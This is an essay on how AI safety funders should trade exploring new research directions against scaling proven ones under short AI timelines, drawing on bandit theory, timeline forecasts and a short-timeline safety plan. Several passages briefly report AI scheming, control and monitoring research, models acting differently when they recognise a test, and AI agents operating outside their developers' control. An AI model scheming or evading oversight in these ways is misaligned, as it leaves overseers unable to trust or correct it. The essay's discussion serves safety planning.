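# Short AI timelines and how much AI safety funders should explore

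## What exploring and exploiting mean for an AI safety funder

AI safety funders are the foundations, individual donors and government programmes that pay for research and policy work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Suppose one of them has a million dollars left to grant this year. It could expand a research group that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and has produced useful results for several years. Or it could fund an untested approach, such as a method for inferring a model's goals from how its internal activity changes during training. The research group is the safer choice. The untested method may well be worthless, but if it works it could deserve far more than a million dollars in later years, and the funder will not find out unless somebody pays to try it.

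In decision theory's terms, a funder exploits by funding what looks best on present evidence, and explores by funding something partly to learn where later money should go. That learning is useful only if there will be later money and time to spend it. Many people who do or fund safety work now expect that AI will quite soon be transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and a "short" timeline puts most of that probability within a few years. A lesson is worth less when there are fewer funding rounds left to apply it, so short timelines look like a reason to stop exploring and spend on what already works.

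Suppose the proven direction, the testing group's kind of work, produces 0.5 units of good per funding round. The new direction produces 1 unit per round with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and one round of funding reveals which. In the first round, the new direction produces 0.3 units on average, so a funder who chooses it gives up 0.2. In the second round, a funder who skipped the trial repeats the proven direction and gets 0.5. A funder who ran the trial gets 1 if the new direction worked and returns to the proven direction for 0.5 if it didn't, which averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The difference of 0.15 is the value of information for that round, meaning how much better the funder can expect to do by choosing after seeing the result instead of before. A gain of 0.15 in one round does not make up for the 0.2 given up in the first, but the gains over enough later rounds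 would.

The information is valuable only because it can change the next grant. If the new direction could never have yielded more than 0.4, the funder would still have learned something from the trial, but the information would have had no value.

When the choice is repeated over many rounds, with any number of options, it becomes a bandit problem. This is the standard model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try another, and the number of pulls left should affect that decision. The funder's equivalent is the horizon, which is the time, or number of funding rounds, left in which anyone can still use a grant's results.

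Grants fit the model imperfectly. A slot machine pays out immediately, with the same odds on the tenth pull as on the first, whereas a research grant may take two years to produce any results, and people then disagree about what they show. A "proven" direction is also only one with a record of useful results. The strength of any such record is disputed, because nobody has yet seen whether the work prevents the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

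### New organisations, new directions, high-variance bets and neglected areas

A start-up with a strange idea in an empty field is a new organisation, pursues a new direction, is a high-variance bet and works in a neglected area. Perhaps such cases are why people so often treat these four features as the same thing, though each can occur without the others.

Two employees leave the testing group and found a second one, which runs the same tests for other AI developers. The organisation is new, but the idea is familiar, plenty of money already goes into such testing, and the funder can guess fairly well what it will get. Funding the new group is seeding, in the sense of giving first money to something that barely exists. But the funder will mostly learn whether these two people can run an organisation, and little about any research direction.

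A new direction is an approach whose value is still largely unknown, even if an old and well-funded laboratory pursues it. For example, such a laboratory might try an untested way of training a monitor that watches another AI system for bad behaviour, a problem many teams already work on. Nobody knows whether the new monitor will beat the old one, but the spread of plausible results is small, from slightly worse to slightly better.

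A high-variance bet is a grant with widely scattered possible results, most of them poor and a few very good. Suppose an established advocacy group asks for money to get a safety bill passed by ordinary lobbying, in a country where several other groups lobby for the same thing. Everyone agrees that such bills pass about one time in twenty. The grant will probably achieve nothing, but it might achieve a great deal. If it fails, the funder's opinion of lobbying will barely change, because everyone expected it to fail.

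An experienced training organisation might work in a neglected area by teaching its usual AI safety course in a country where nobody else funds one. The method is familiar and the results are predictable. The area is neglected only because so little money goes into it.

The horizon matters most for new directions, because part of the case for them is that their lessons can be used later. The lobbying grant and the course abroad can be justified by their own expected results, if those arrive in time. A short horizon affects a new organisation mainly through delay, since hiring and setting up take months. *Navigating Transformative AI*, an outline of the large funder Coefficient Giving's AI programme, appeals for founders to start new organisations, and how much exploration results depends on what those founders then do. Scaling, or enlarging something that already works, can also involve exploration,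 since it may be unclear whether a method that works with ten people still works with a hundred.

### Diminishing returns

Funders look for neglected areas because of diminishing returns. People tend to do the cheap and promising work first, so later money buys less. In a series of posts for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so that each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

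*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as completely solved once total spending reaches a critical threshold D, which nobody knows. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture (both Cotton-Barratt's examples), it is hard to guess even how many digits the cost has. One way to express that much ignorance is to give every doubling the same chance, so that D is as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $100 million and $200 million. The second interval is a hundred times as wide, so each dollar in it is a hundredth as likely to be the one that reaches the threshold. In general, where a field has already spent x, an extra dollar adds about k/x to the chance of success, with k a constant for the problem. Adding up k/x over every dollar from some starting amount a to R gives k × log(R/a),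 which is the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt also found roughly logarithmic returns for research fields, which hold many problems.

If one field has received $2 million and another $200 million, and k is the same for both, an extra dollar does 100 times as much in the small field. For the funder's whole million, the ratio falls to about 81 (log(3/2) ≈ 0.405 against log(201/200) ≈ 0.005), because returns fall as the money is spent. If each doubling of spending adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the million adds 2.9 points in the small field and 0.04 in the large one.

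That multiplier deserves some suspicion because it is large and rests on so little information. The two fields seldom have the same k. Some areas are empty because competent people looked and left, and if the large field's k is 81 times the small one's, the advantage is gone. The result also depends on the logarithm. On a gentler curve, where the value of an extra dollar falls as 1/x^0.375, the hundredfold ratio shrinks to 5.6. The rule also makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so it is least trustworthy for an approach on which nobody has spent anything. Still, an 81-fold advantage is large enough that the small field can remain the better choice even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about it.

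### What ends the horizon

People who say that little time is left may have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the arrival of AI with a particular ability, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.

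For a funder of human-directed safety work, the horizon naturally ends at the point of no return, because no result from a grant can help after it. This is also the hardest endpoint to put a date on. Forecasters mostly predict capabilities, so funders tend to use the date for automated AI research or for transformative AI as their deadline. Either date can mislead, because the point of no return might come much later, or it might come first if developers hand crucial work to systems they cannot control before those systems have transformed anything.

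One reason for a gap is that automating AI research may not lead straight to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two as separate questions. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates further only if better AI keeps producing enough additional progress, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent that. After seeing the evidence of November 2026, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting early automation, but only moderately towards expecting runaway acceleration afterwards. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster.

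Forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggest how large the gap is. According to a post on the blog Multiplier, he gives full automation of AI research roughly a 25% chance by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. When asked when the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future will be made, he endorsed a later spread: about 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. If the importance within 2033–2036 is spread evenly, the halfway mark comes around the end of 2034, almost four years after the median date for automation. A funder that runs one round a year, starting in 2027, would complete four rounds before March 2031 and eight by the end of 2034.

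These importance figures cover every major decision about AI, including how to use it well once the worst dangers have passed, so they don't forecast the point of no return. Research funded today may not affect many of those decisions. The post also weights each period by how much good a given effort would do in it, which shifts the distribution towards the nearer years. Even so, a funder who treats the median date for automated research as the deadline may be leaving out half of what it cares about.

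### Why many people expect little time

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure is the "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

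METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust.

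Forecasters reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and relays a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

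ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months at METR's pace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a larger discrepancy. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measurements give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI finds in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a lag of about a year and a half if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests. Naam's data suggest that it improves more slowly and that the gap is widening, in which case the lag could be far longer.

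Judgment is another weak point, especially for research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI Futures forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that no one knows which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

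Some forecasts from outside this circle are much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The panel used a demanding definition, which required AI to surpass the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. It also answered in April and May, before the November evidence. Recent track records favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. But 18 months of progress is a limited test of a forecast for 2050.

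Corrections can also overshoot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January guess, though the comparison is loose because the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

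## Why the best amount of exploration falls as time runs out

Whichever forecast a funder believes, it still has to work out how the number of remaining rounds should affect its grants. The example with two directions is simple enough to solve exactly.

Let n be the number of funding rounds left, p the chance that the new direction works, and s the proven direction's payoff per round, which was 0.5 before. A success counts as 1 only by choice of unit, so s is the proven direction's payoff as a fraction of the new direction's payoff if it works.

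A funder that ignores the new direction collects s in every round, or ns in total. A funder that tries it straight away will, with probability p, find that it works, stay with it and collect 1 in all n rounds. With probability 1 − p the trial fails, and the funder collects nothing in that round and s in each of the n − 1 rounds that follow. On average, then, trying the new direction yields

pn + (1 − p)(n − 1)s.

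This is at least as much as ns when

p × n(1 − s) ≥ (1 − p) × s.

The left side is the expected gain. A direction that works pays 1 − s more than the proven one, and it does so in all n rounds. The right side is the expected loss, which is one round of the proven payoff, given up for nothing if the trial fails. The funder pays for a failure once but profits from a success in every remaining round, and this is the whole reason the horizon matters. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the trial is worthwhile:

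p ≥ s / (s + n(1 − s)).

With s = 0.5, the threshold simplifies to 1/(n + 1), which is 9% with ten rounds left, 25% with three and 50% with one. In the last round, nobody can use what they learn later, so the new direction has to match the proven one on its own expected payoff. The direction with a 30% chance of working is worth trying with three rounds left but not with two, when the threshold is 33%.

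| Rounds left | Threshold if the proven direction pays 0.2 | If it pays 0.5 | If it pays 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The required odds of success are s to n(1 − s), so halving the number of rounds doubles those odds. This hardly matters at long horizons, where the required chance is very small and stays small when the odds double. In the middle column, going from twenty rounds to ten raises the threshold by about four percentage points, while going from three rounds to one raises it by twenty-five.

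The choice of endpoint can therefore change a funder's decision. On Greenblatt's forecasts, a funder with annual rounds has either four or eight left, depending on the endpoint. With s = 0.5, the threshold is 20% for four rounds and 11% for eight. A direction with a 15% chance of working would meet the threshold with eight rounds left but not with four.

In this example, any worthwhile trial is best run immediately, because each round of delay removes one round in which a success could produce gains. For the direction with a 30% chance, delaying by one round lowers the expected gain by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 units. Because the threshold only rises as time runs out, a funder that rejected a direction with ten rounds left has no reason to try it with five left, unless it has learned something in the meantime.

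### When one round does not settle the question

One round of a trial seldom shows clearly whether a method works. A promising method can have a poor first year, and a hopeless one can do well by chance. The problem is much harder as a result, because the funder has to decide after each round whether the evidence so far justifies another. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), the biostatistician William Thompson first stated this problem in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. The mathematician Peter Whittle later joked about how much it had exhausted Allied analysts during the war.

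The exact solution works backwards from the deadline. In the last round, the best choice is the option with the highest expected payoff. Given that, one can find the best choice in the second-to-last round for every possible record of successes and failures, then in the round before it, and so on. The number of possible records grows quickly, though Jacko found that computers can solve much larger cases than most researchers assume. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) explains that with many rounds left, it is worth giving up some immediate payoff to look for a better option, but as the deadline approaches, options with a high average payoff become more attractive even if there is little left to learn about them.

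The problem has a neat solution when the choice is between one option with an unknown payoff and one with a known payoff, a case that Russell Bradt, S. M. Johnson and Samuel Karlin studied in 1956. A funder faces this choice when it compares a single new direction with a proven one, provided the proven direction's payoff really is no longer in doubt. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this a one-armed bandit because only one option has an unknown payoff.

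Bradt, Johnson and Karlin's solution gives the unknown option an index, which depends only on current beliefs about that option and the number of rounds left. The index is the sure payoff per round that would make the chooser indifferent between taking it and trying the unknown option, with the freedom to give up on that option at any point. The chooser should try the unknown option as long as its index is higher than the known option's payoff.

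In the two-direction example, solving the threshold formula for s instead of p gives the index, pn / (1 − p + pn). The direction with a 30% chance of success has an index of 0.81 with ten rounds left, 0.56 with three, 0.46 with two and 0.30 with one. Its expected payoff in the next round is always 0.3, so any excess over 0.3 is the value of what funders might learn from the trial, which falls to zero in the last round.

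Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, extended this result to many other ways of weighting early and late payoffs. They proved that, under these weightings, someone who has chosen the known option once should stay with it. Funding the known option reveals nothing about the unknown one and leaves less time to use a discovery. The best plan is therefore to do all the exploring before settling. This holds only if all the evidence comes from the chooser's own trials. A safety funder who hears that another funder's grant has succeeded, or that a new AI model has made an old idea practical, would be right to explore again.

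### How fast the bonus falls

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out roughly how large the index is when payoffs follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each round's payoff varies around the option's true average with a standard deviation of 1. The chooser doesn't know that average, and its beliefs about it form another bell curve, with mean ν and standard deviation σ. Beliefs after taking all the evidence into account are called posterior beliefs, so ν is the posterior mean. The index is

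ν + √(2σ² log β),

where log is the natural logarithm and β, with m rounds left, is at most m / (log m)^1.5. Lattimore also proved a lower bound on β, which for large m differs from the upper one only by a constant factor.

The square root is the exploration bonus. This bound caps it at about 3.43σ with 10,000 rounds left and 2.15σ with 100, so losing 99% of the rounds lowers the cap by little more than a third.

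The formula is unreliable below about five rounds, where it starts to rise again as m falls. But the reasoning behind the upper bound still applies. The best possible result is to keep a good option for all m rounds and drop a bad one after a single round, which requires one round to reveal everything, as it does in the two-direction example. Solving this ideal case directly gives a ceiling of 1.72σ with 100 rounds left, 0.90σ with ten, 0.64σ with five, 0.28σ with two and zero with one. The ceiling falls by 0.82σ as the rounds left drop from 100 to ten, and by another 0.90σ as they drop from ten to one.

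Noise makes the true bonus smaller than these ceilings. With two rounds left and σ = 1, Lattimore calculates a bonus of 0.195, compared with 0.28 if one round revealed everything.

Most applications of bandit theory, such as choosing which advertisement to show, involve thousands of rounds, so a somewhat earlier deadline barely changes the best amount of exploration. A safety funder with annual rounds and a short timeline has fewer than ten, so each lost round lowers the best amount much more. The number of rounds matters here rather than the number of years, and a funder whose trials take two years to report has half as many rounds.

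The bonus also depends on how much the funder still has to learn (σ). In the two-round case, halving the variance of the chooser's beliefs reduces the bonus from 0.195 to 0.113. The untested monitor would get hardly any bonus even with a long horizon, because its plausible results fall in a narrow range. An approach that might be useless or the best in the field would get a large bonus.

### Several unknown options

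With more than one unknown option, the natural rule is to calculate an index for each and fund the one with the highest index. In 1979 John Gittins proved that this rule is optimal when the horizon is infinite and each round counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. The rule is only a good approximation when there is a deadline.

Lattimore gives a counterexample with just two rounds. One option has an expected payoff of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 0.5. The index rule picks the less uncertain option once its expected payoff exceeds about 0.082, but the more uncertain option is better until that payoff reaches about 0.116. The rule errs because each index compares its option with an imaginary sure payoff, while the chooser's actual alternative is another option with an uncertain payoff.

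The error seems to be small in practice. When Lattimore compared the index rule with the exact optimum for two unknown options over 2,000 rounds, the two performed almost identically. A funder's estimates of p are guesses, so this error matters far less than the model's assumptions that trials give results promptly, that the funder tries one thing at a time, that every round's payoff counts, and that somebody knows the deadline.

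### An unlimited supply of new directions

After a failed trial, a funder could also try another new direction instead of returning to the proven one. Suppose many directions are untried, each with an independent 30% chance of working, and the proven direction still pays 0.5. The threshold stays the same, so another trial is worthwhile as long as at least three rounds remain. A funder with ten rounds should keep trying new directions until one works or eight have failed, although the chance that all eight fail is only about 6%. A funder with four rounds should stop after two failures.

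Less promising directions stop being worth trying much earlier. If each has a 10% chance of working, a trial is worthwhile only if at least nine rounds remain. A funder with ten rounds could justify at most two trials, and a funder with eight could justify none.

Berry and colleagues studied a more general version, in which each option has its own success rate, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chooser wants as few failures as possible over n rounds. One of their strategies is to drop each option the first time it fails and settle on the first option to produce √n successes in a row. If the chooser reaches option number √n before that happens, the chooser settles on the option with the best record. With this strategy, the share of failures is at most about 2/√n, and no strategy can get it below √(2/n).

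With 100 rounds, that means trying up to ten options and failing 14% to 20% of the time. With 10,000 rounds, it means trying up to a hundred options and failing 1.4% to 2% of the time. The number of options worth trying grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so a funder left with a quarter of its rounds should halve the number of directions it is willing to try. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (2018) later gave an optimal algorithm for this problem, which decides whether to keep testing an option by comparing its plausible range of payoffs with a target value.

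Someone with less time should try fewer things in total but spend a larger share of the time searching. Another of Berry and colleagues' near-best strategies reserves the first √n × log n rounds for learning, which is 46 rounds out of 100 but only 921 out of 10,000. In this model nothing is proven at the start, so the chooser has to search for something worth repeating. A funder with a decent proven direction can skip that search, so it would be a mistake to read the larger share as advice to all funders with short timelines. In the example with 30% chances, the longest possible run of trials falls from eight rounds in ten to two in four.

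When time is limited, it also matters how quickly you give up on a weak option. Berry and colleagues consider a strategy that tolerates one failure from the first option, two in a row from the second, three in a row from the third and so on. Given infinite time, it does as well as any other strategy. Over 500 rounds, it succeeds only 79% of the time, against 92% for their best strategy, because it spends so long on clearly mediocre options.

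Dropping an option after one failure would still be a poor rule for research grants. Berry and colleagues point out that the rule would have firms fire many employees over a single mistake, and that workers may improve with experience, which their model leaves out. If even the best option fails fairly often, the best strategies are quite different. The model also treats all untried options as alike and ignores the cost of testing them. Funders can see differences between research directions before funding them, and a sensible funder would try the most promising first. The extra trials allowed by a longer horizon would then go to weaker ideas, which is another reason a longer horizon adds less than it might seem to.

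### The 37% rule

A popular shortcut for deciding how long to explore comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews a fixed number of candidates in random order and must hire or permanently reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank each candidate against those already interviewed, and succeeds only by hiring the best candidate of all. For a long list, the best strategy is to reject the first 37% (more exactly, a fraction 1/e) and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37% of the time.

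In an online discussion about planning a career around AI timelines, one commenter who expected dangerous AI in about 15 years applied the rule and got five or six years of exploring. The commenter also noticed that the answer depended on when the exploring had begun. Counting earlier work as a software engineer left about three years, and also counting a computer science degree left less than one, even though the time ahead was still 15 years. A bandit problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because past exploration affects the best choice only through what the person now believes.

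The secretary problem's rule fits grants even less well. A funder can return to the proven direction after a failed trial, and funding the second-best direction still does some good. Taken literally, the rule would have the funder turn down every applicant for the first 37% of the time. The most serious mismatch is that the secretary problem leaves out the loss from finding a good option late, which is what makes short timelines matter. The employer loses nothing by hiring late, while a funder that finds an excellent direction in the last round gets only one round's use out of it.

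### Whether people explore less when fewer choices remain

In an experiment published in 2014, Wilson, Geana and colleagues tested whether ordinary people adjust as an ideal chooser would in theory. In their Horizon Task, 31 Princeton students each played 320 short games, choosing between two slot machines on a screen. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around an average that stayed fixed for the whole game.

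The computer chose the first four plays. In some games the students saw two results from each machine, and in others three from one and one from the other. They then had either one free choice or six, and the screen showed them which. Dictating the first plays solved a problem in earlier experiments. People who choose freely mostly play the machine that pays better, so the machine they know less about usually also looks worse. When they avoid it, nobody can tell whether the reason is its payoff or a lack of curiosity. The researchers analysed only the first free choice, when students in short and long games had seen the same number of results and differed only in how many choices remained.

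The students did explore more when they had longer to use the results. With six choices left, they picked the less familiar machine half the time even when it had paid 8 points less on average. Of the 30 students analyzed, 25 valued information more in the long games than in the short ones. In a follow-up experiment with wheels of fortune, participants chose a wheel with some hidden numbers 38% of the time when they had a single spin, and 56% of the time on the first of five spins.

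But the students also valued information more than an ideal player would, and 28 of the 30 chose more randomly in long games. An ideal player would never choose at random in this task. The randomness appears to be real, not a pattern that simple models miss. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled Horizon Task data from 1,392 participants and more than 1.2 million trials, and tried to predict the choices with neural networks. The networks fitted the behaviour better than the traditional model, but choices in long games were still harder to predict than choices in short ones.

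Students' choices in a game with points and instant feedback are weak evidence of how professional grantmakers behave. If funders behave similarly, their instinct to explore less as a deadline approaches is probably right, but it is a much less reliable guide to how much less they should explore. Some of the exploration they cut might also have had little value, since a funder that becomes less choosy when it has plenty of time will back some new directions that could never have changed its later grants.

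## The argument for moving money to proven work

The bandit models give funders a reason to explore less as time runs out, but a funder can accept all of them and still seed new directions for years. To conclude that it should stop, it also needs some beliefs about safety research itself. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Few funding rounds remain.
2. A new direction needs longer than that to produce something that AI developers or governments use.
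3. Some existing work reduces risk and can absorb more money at similar value.
4. Results that arrive after the deadline are worthless.
5. Good done in each round adds up.

If all five premises hold, funders should stop backing new research directions and use the money to scale up proven ones. Premises 1, 2 and 4 together imply that a new direction won't produce benefits in time, and premises 3 and 5 imply that the money has a better use. The argument needs both conclusions, because if existing work did no good, the funder would give up nothing by trying even a very unlikely idea. This section starts with premises 2 and 3, and later sections test the others.

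### From Ord to the short-timeline plans

Much of this reasoning goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord, who asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. He argued that research on a specific threat tends to do more good later, because people understand distant threats poorly, a problem he called nearsightedness. Early researchers may work on the wrong danger, or on something that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Other work does more good early: setting the direction of the whole effort, improving skills and organisations, and growth, such as recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times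 as much value.

Exploration is largely course-setting, so on this view it should come early. Ord assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The case for growth depends heavily on that assumption. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one recruit becomes about 95 people after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five. Even on Ord's original schedule, the emphasis would have started to shift towards direct work around 2024.

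But direct work isn't necessarily proven work. Nearsightedness is a reason to expect research designed close to the danger to be better aimed than older research, because by then people can study the systems that worry them. A new method for monitoring the AI models of 2026 is direct work in Ord's sense, and nobody could have designed it well in 2014. His argument supports moving from recruitment and general strategy to research on the threat itself, whether the approach is old or new.

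Ord made one exception, for research whose stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Such research has to start early because adding people later won't speed it up much, so with a short horizon it may already be too late to begin. He was less certain of this factor than of the others, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also treated the date of the danger as roughly known. Cotton-Barratt later modelled how to spread work over time when that date is uncertain.

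A much more urgent version came from Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend). In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) asked what a developer should do if it expected AI to be able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that the two or three years left would bring no major breakthroughs in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or in methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check. Safety researchers would have to manage with somewhat better versions of the tools they already had.

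Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements were that nobody should be able to steal the model and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research must not be scheming successfully. His top priorities were therefore security, evaluations, research on scheming, close monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and "control", meaning precautions designed to work even if the model is scheming. He also wanted developers to keep the written reasoning readable. He put basic interpretability research in a second tier. He wanted it to continue, but he thought that with so little time, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

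Similar advice spread among people working on AI policy in early 2025, and some of them wanted to heavily discount any plan that needed several years of work. Others kept looking for better plans, and someone organised a contest for them in July 2025. A March 2026 post was titled *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*. Hobbhahn's own window of two or three years ends between January 2027 and January 2028.

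It would be easy to read his plan as a call to enlarge whatever already works, but a lot of what he wanted did not exist yet. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work in practice. He wanted something like a hundred times more control research, and he wanted developers to apply it to their most advanced systems, when earlier work had mostly used simpler ones. A funder who followed him would move money from basic to applied research, and much of the applied research would still be exploration, though of a kind that reports quickly. (He also runs an organisation that does evaluations, one of the areas for which he asked for more money. That doesn't make him wrong, but a funder should want to hear it from other people too.)

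One reader replied that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time. If they might react in time, a short-timeline plan would also include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, and detailed proposals ready for when governments become alarmed. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough either. A short horizon rules out slow work, but a funder still has many quick options and little guidance on choosing among them.

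### The threshold for slow trials

The two-direction example has so far assumed that one round of funding reveals whether a new direction works. Suppose instead that it takes d rounds, and that the funder has to keep paying throughout. A failure now costs d rounds of the proven payoff instead of one, so the trial is worthwhile when

p × n(1 − s) ≥ (1 − p) × ds.

With s = 0.5, the lowest acceptable chance of success is d/(n + d). With six rounds left, that is 14% for a one-round trial and 33% for a three-round trial.

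This calculation favours slow research because it assumes that a successful direction is worth 1 in every round, including during the trial. Many research programmes produce nothing usable for years. If a direction is worth nothing until its trial ends, the threshold becomes d/(n − d), or 100% for a three-round trial with six rounds left. Even a direction certain to succeed would only break even, since three rounds at 1 are worth the same as six rounds at 0.5.

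A funder might, however, pay for a single round of slow research, return to the proven direction while waiting for the results, and switch if they are good. The trial then means giving up only one round of the proven payoff, and the threshold is 1/(n − d). The table compares the three cases for a direction that takes three rounds to show whether it works.

| Rounds left | Funded for three rounds, useful from the start | Funded for three rounds, useful only afterwards | Funded for one round, useful after three |
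|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 43% | 14% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 43% | never | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | never | never |

Cheap but slow projects look good when a funder has eight or ten rounds left, but they abruptly stop being worth funding as that number falls. On Greenblatt's forecasts, a three-year project that needs only one year's money would need a 20% chance of working to be worth funding with eight annual rounds left, and would have to be certain to work with four left.

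All these figures assume that a successful new direction is twice as good as the proven one. If it is five times as good, a three-round trial with six rounds left needs only a 25% chance of working, where before it had to be certain to work. But a new direction doesn't help, however good it is, if its results come after the deadline. The second premise is that this is true of new directions in general. Whether that premise is right depends on how long safety research takes to reach the people who could use it.

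### How long past research took to reach developers

The slowest of four well-known successes is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI made language models trained with human feedback the default for customers of its programming interface in January 2022, four years and seven months later. In 2026 the method and its descendants are a standard part of training. Hobbhahn thinks it works better than he would have expected around 2020, but worries that it can instil values so firmly that models will scheme to protect them.

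Dangerous-capability evaluations took only about a year to go from a new project to tests of a major model. The team that became METR began this work in 2022, and OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests that the team had run before the model's release. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators access to their best internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside the companies' control.

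Developers have adopted such tests, but many are becoming less useful, because a test no longer shows how capable models are once they pass nearly all of it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, most of the company's tests of autonomy had reached that point, and its judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

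Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers then try to interpret. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described their use on language models in December 2022. Anthropic used the technique in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released two years and nine months later, in September 2025. The technique's value is disputed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from it in March 2025, after finding that a simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests. In 2023, the researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had objected that interpretability was drawing talent away from more useful work. Developers still look inside their models. In early 2026, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Opus 4.6 shows when it recognises a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly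 more common.

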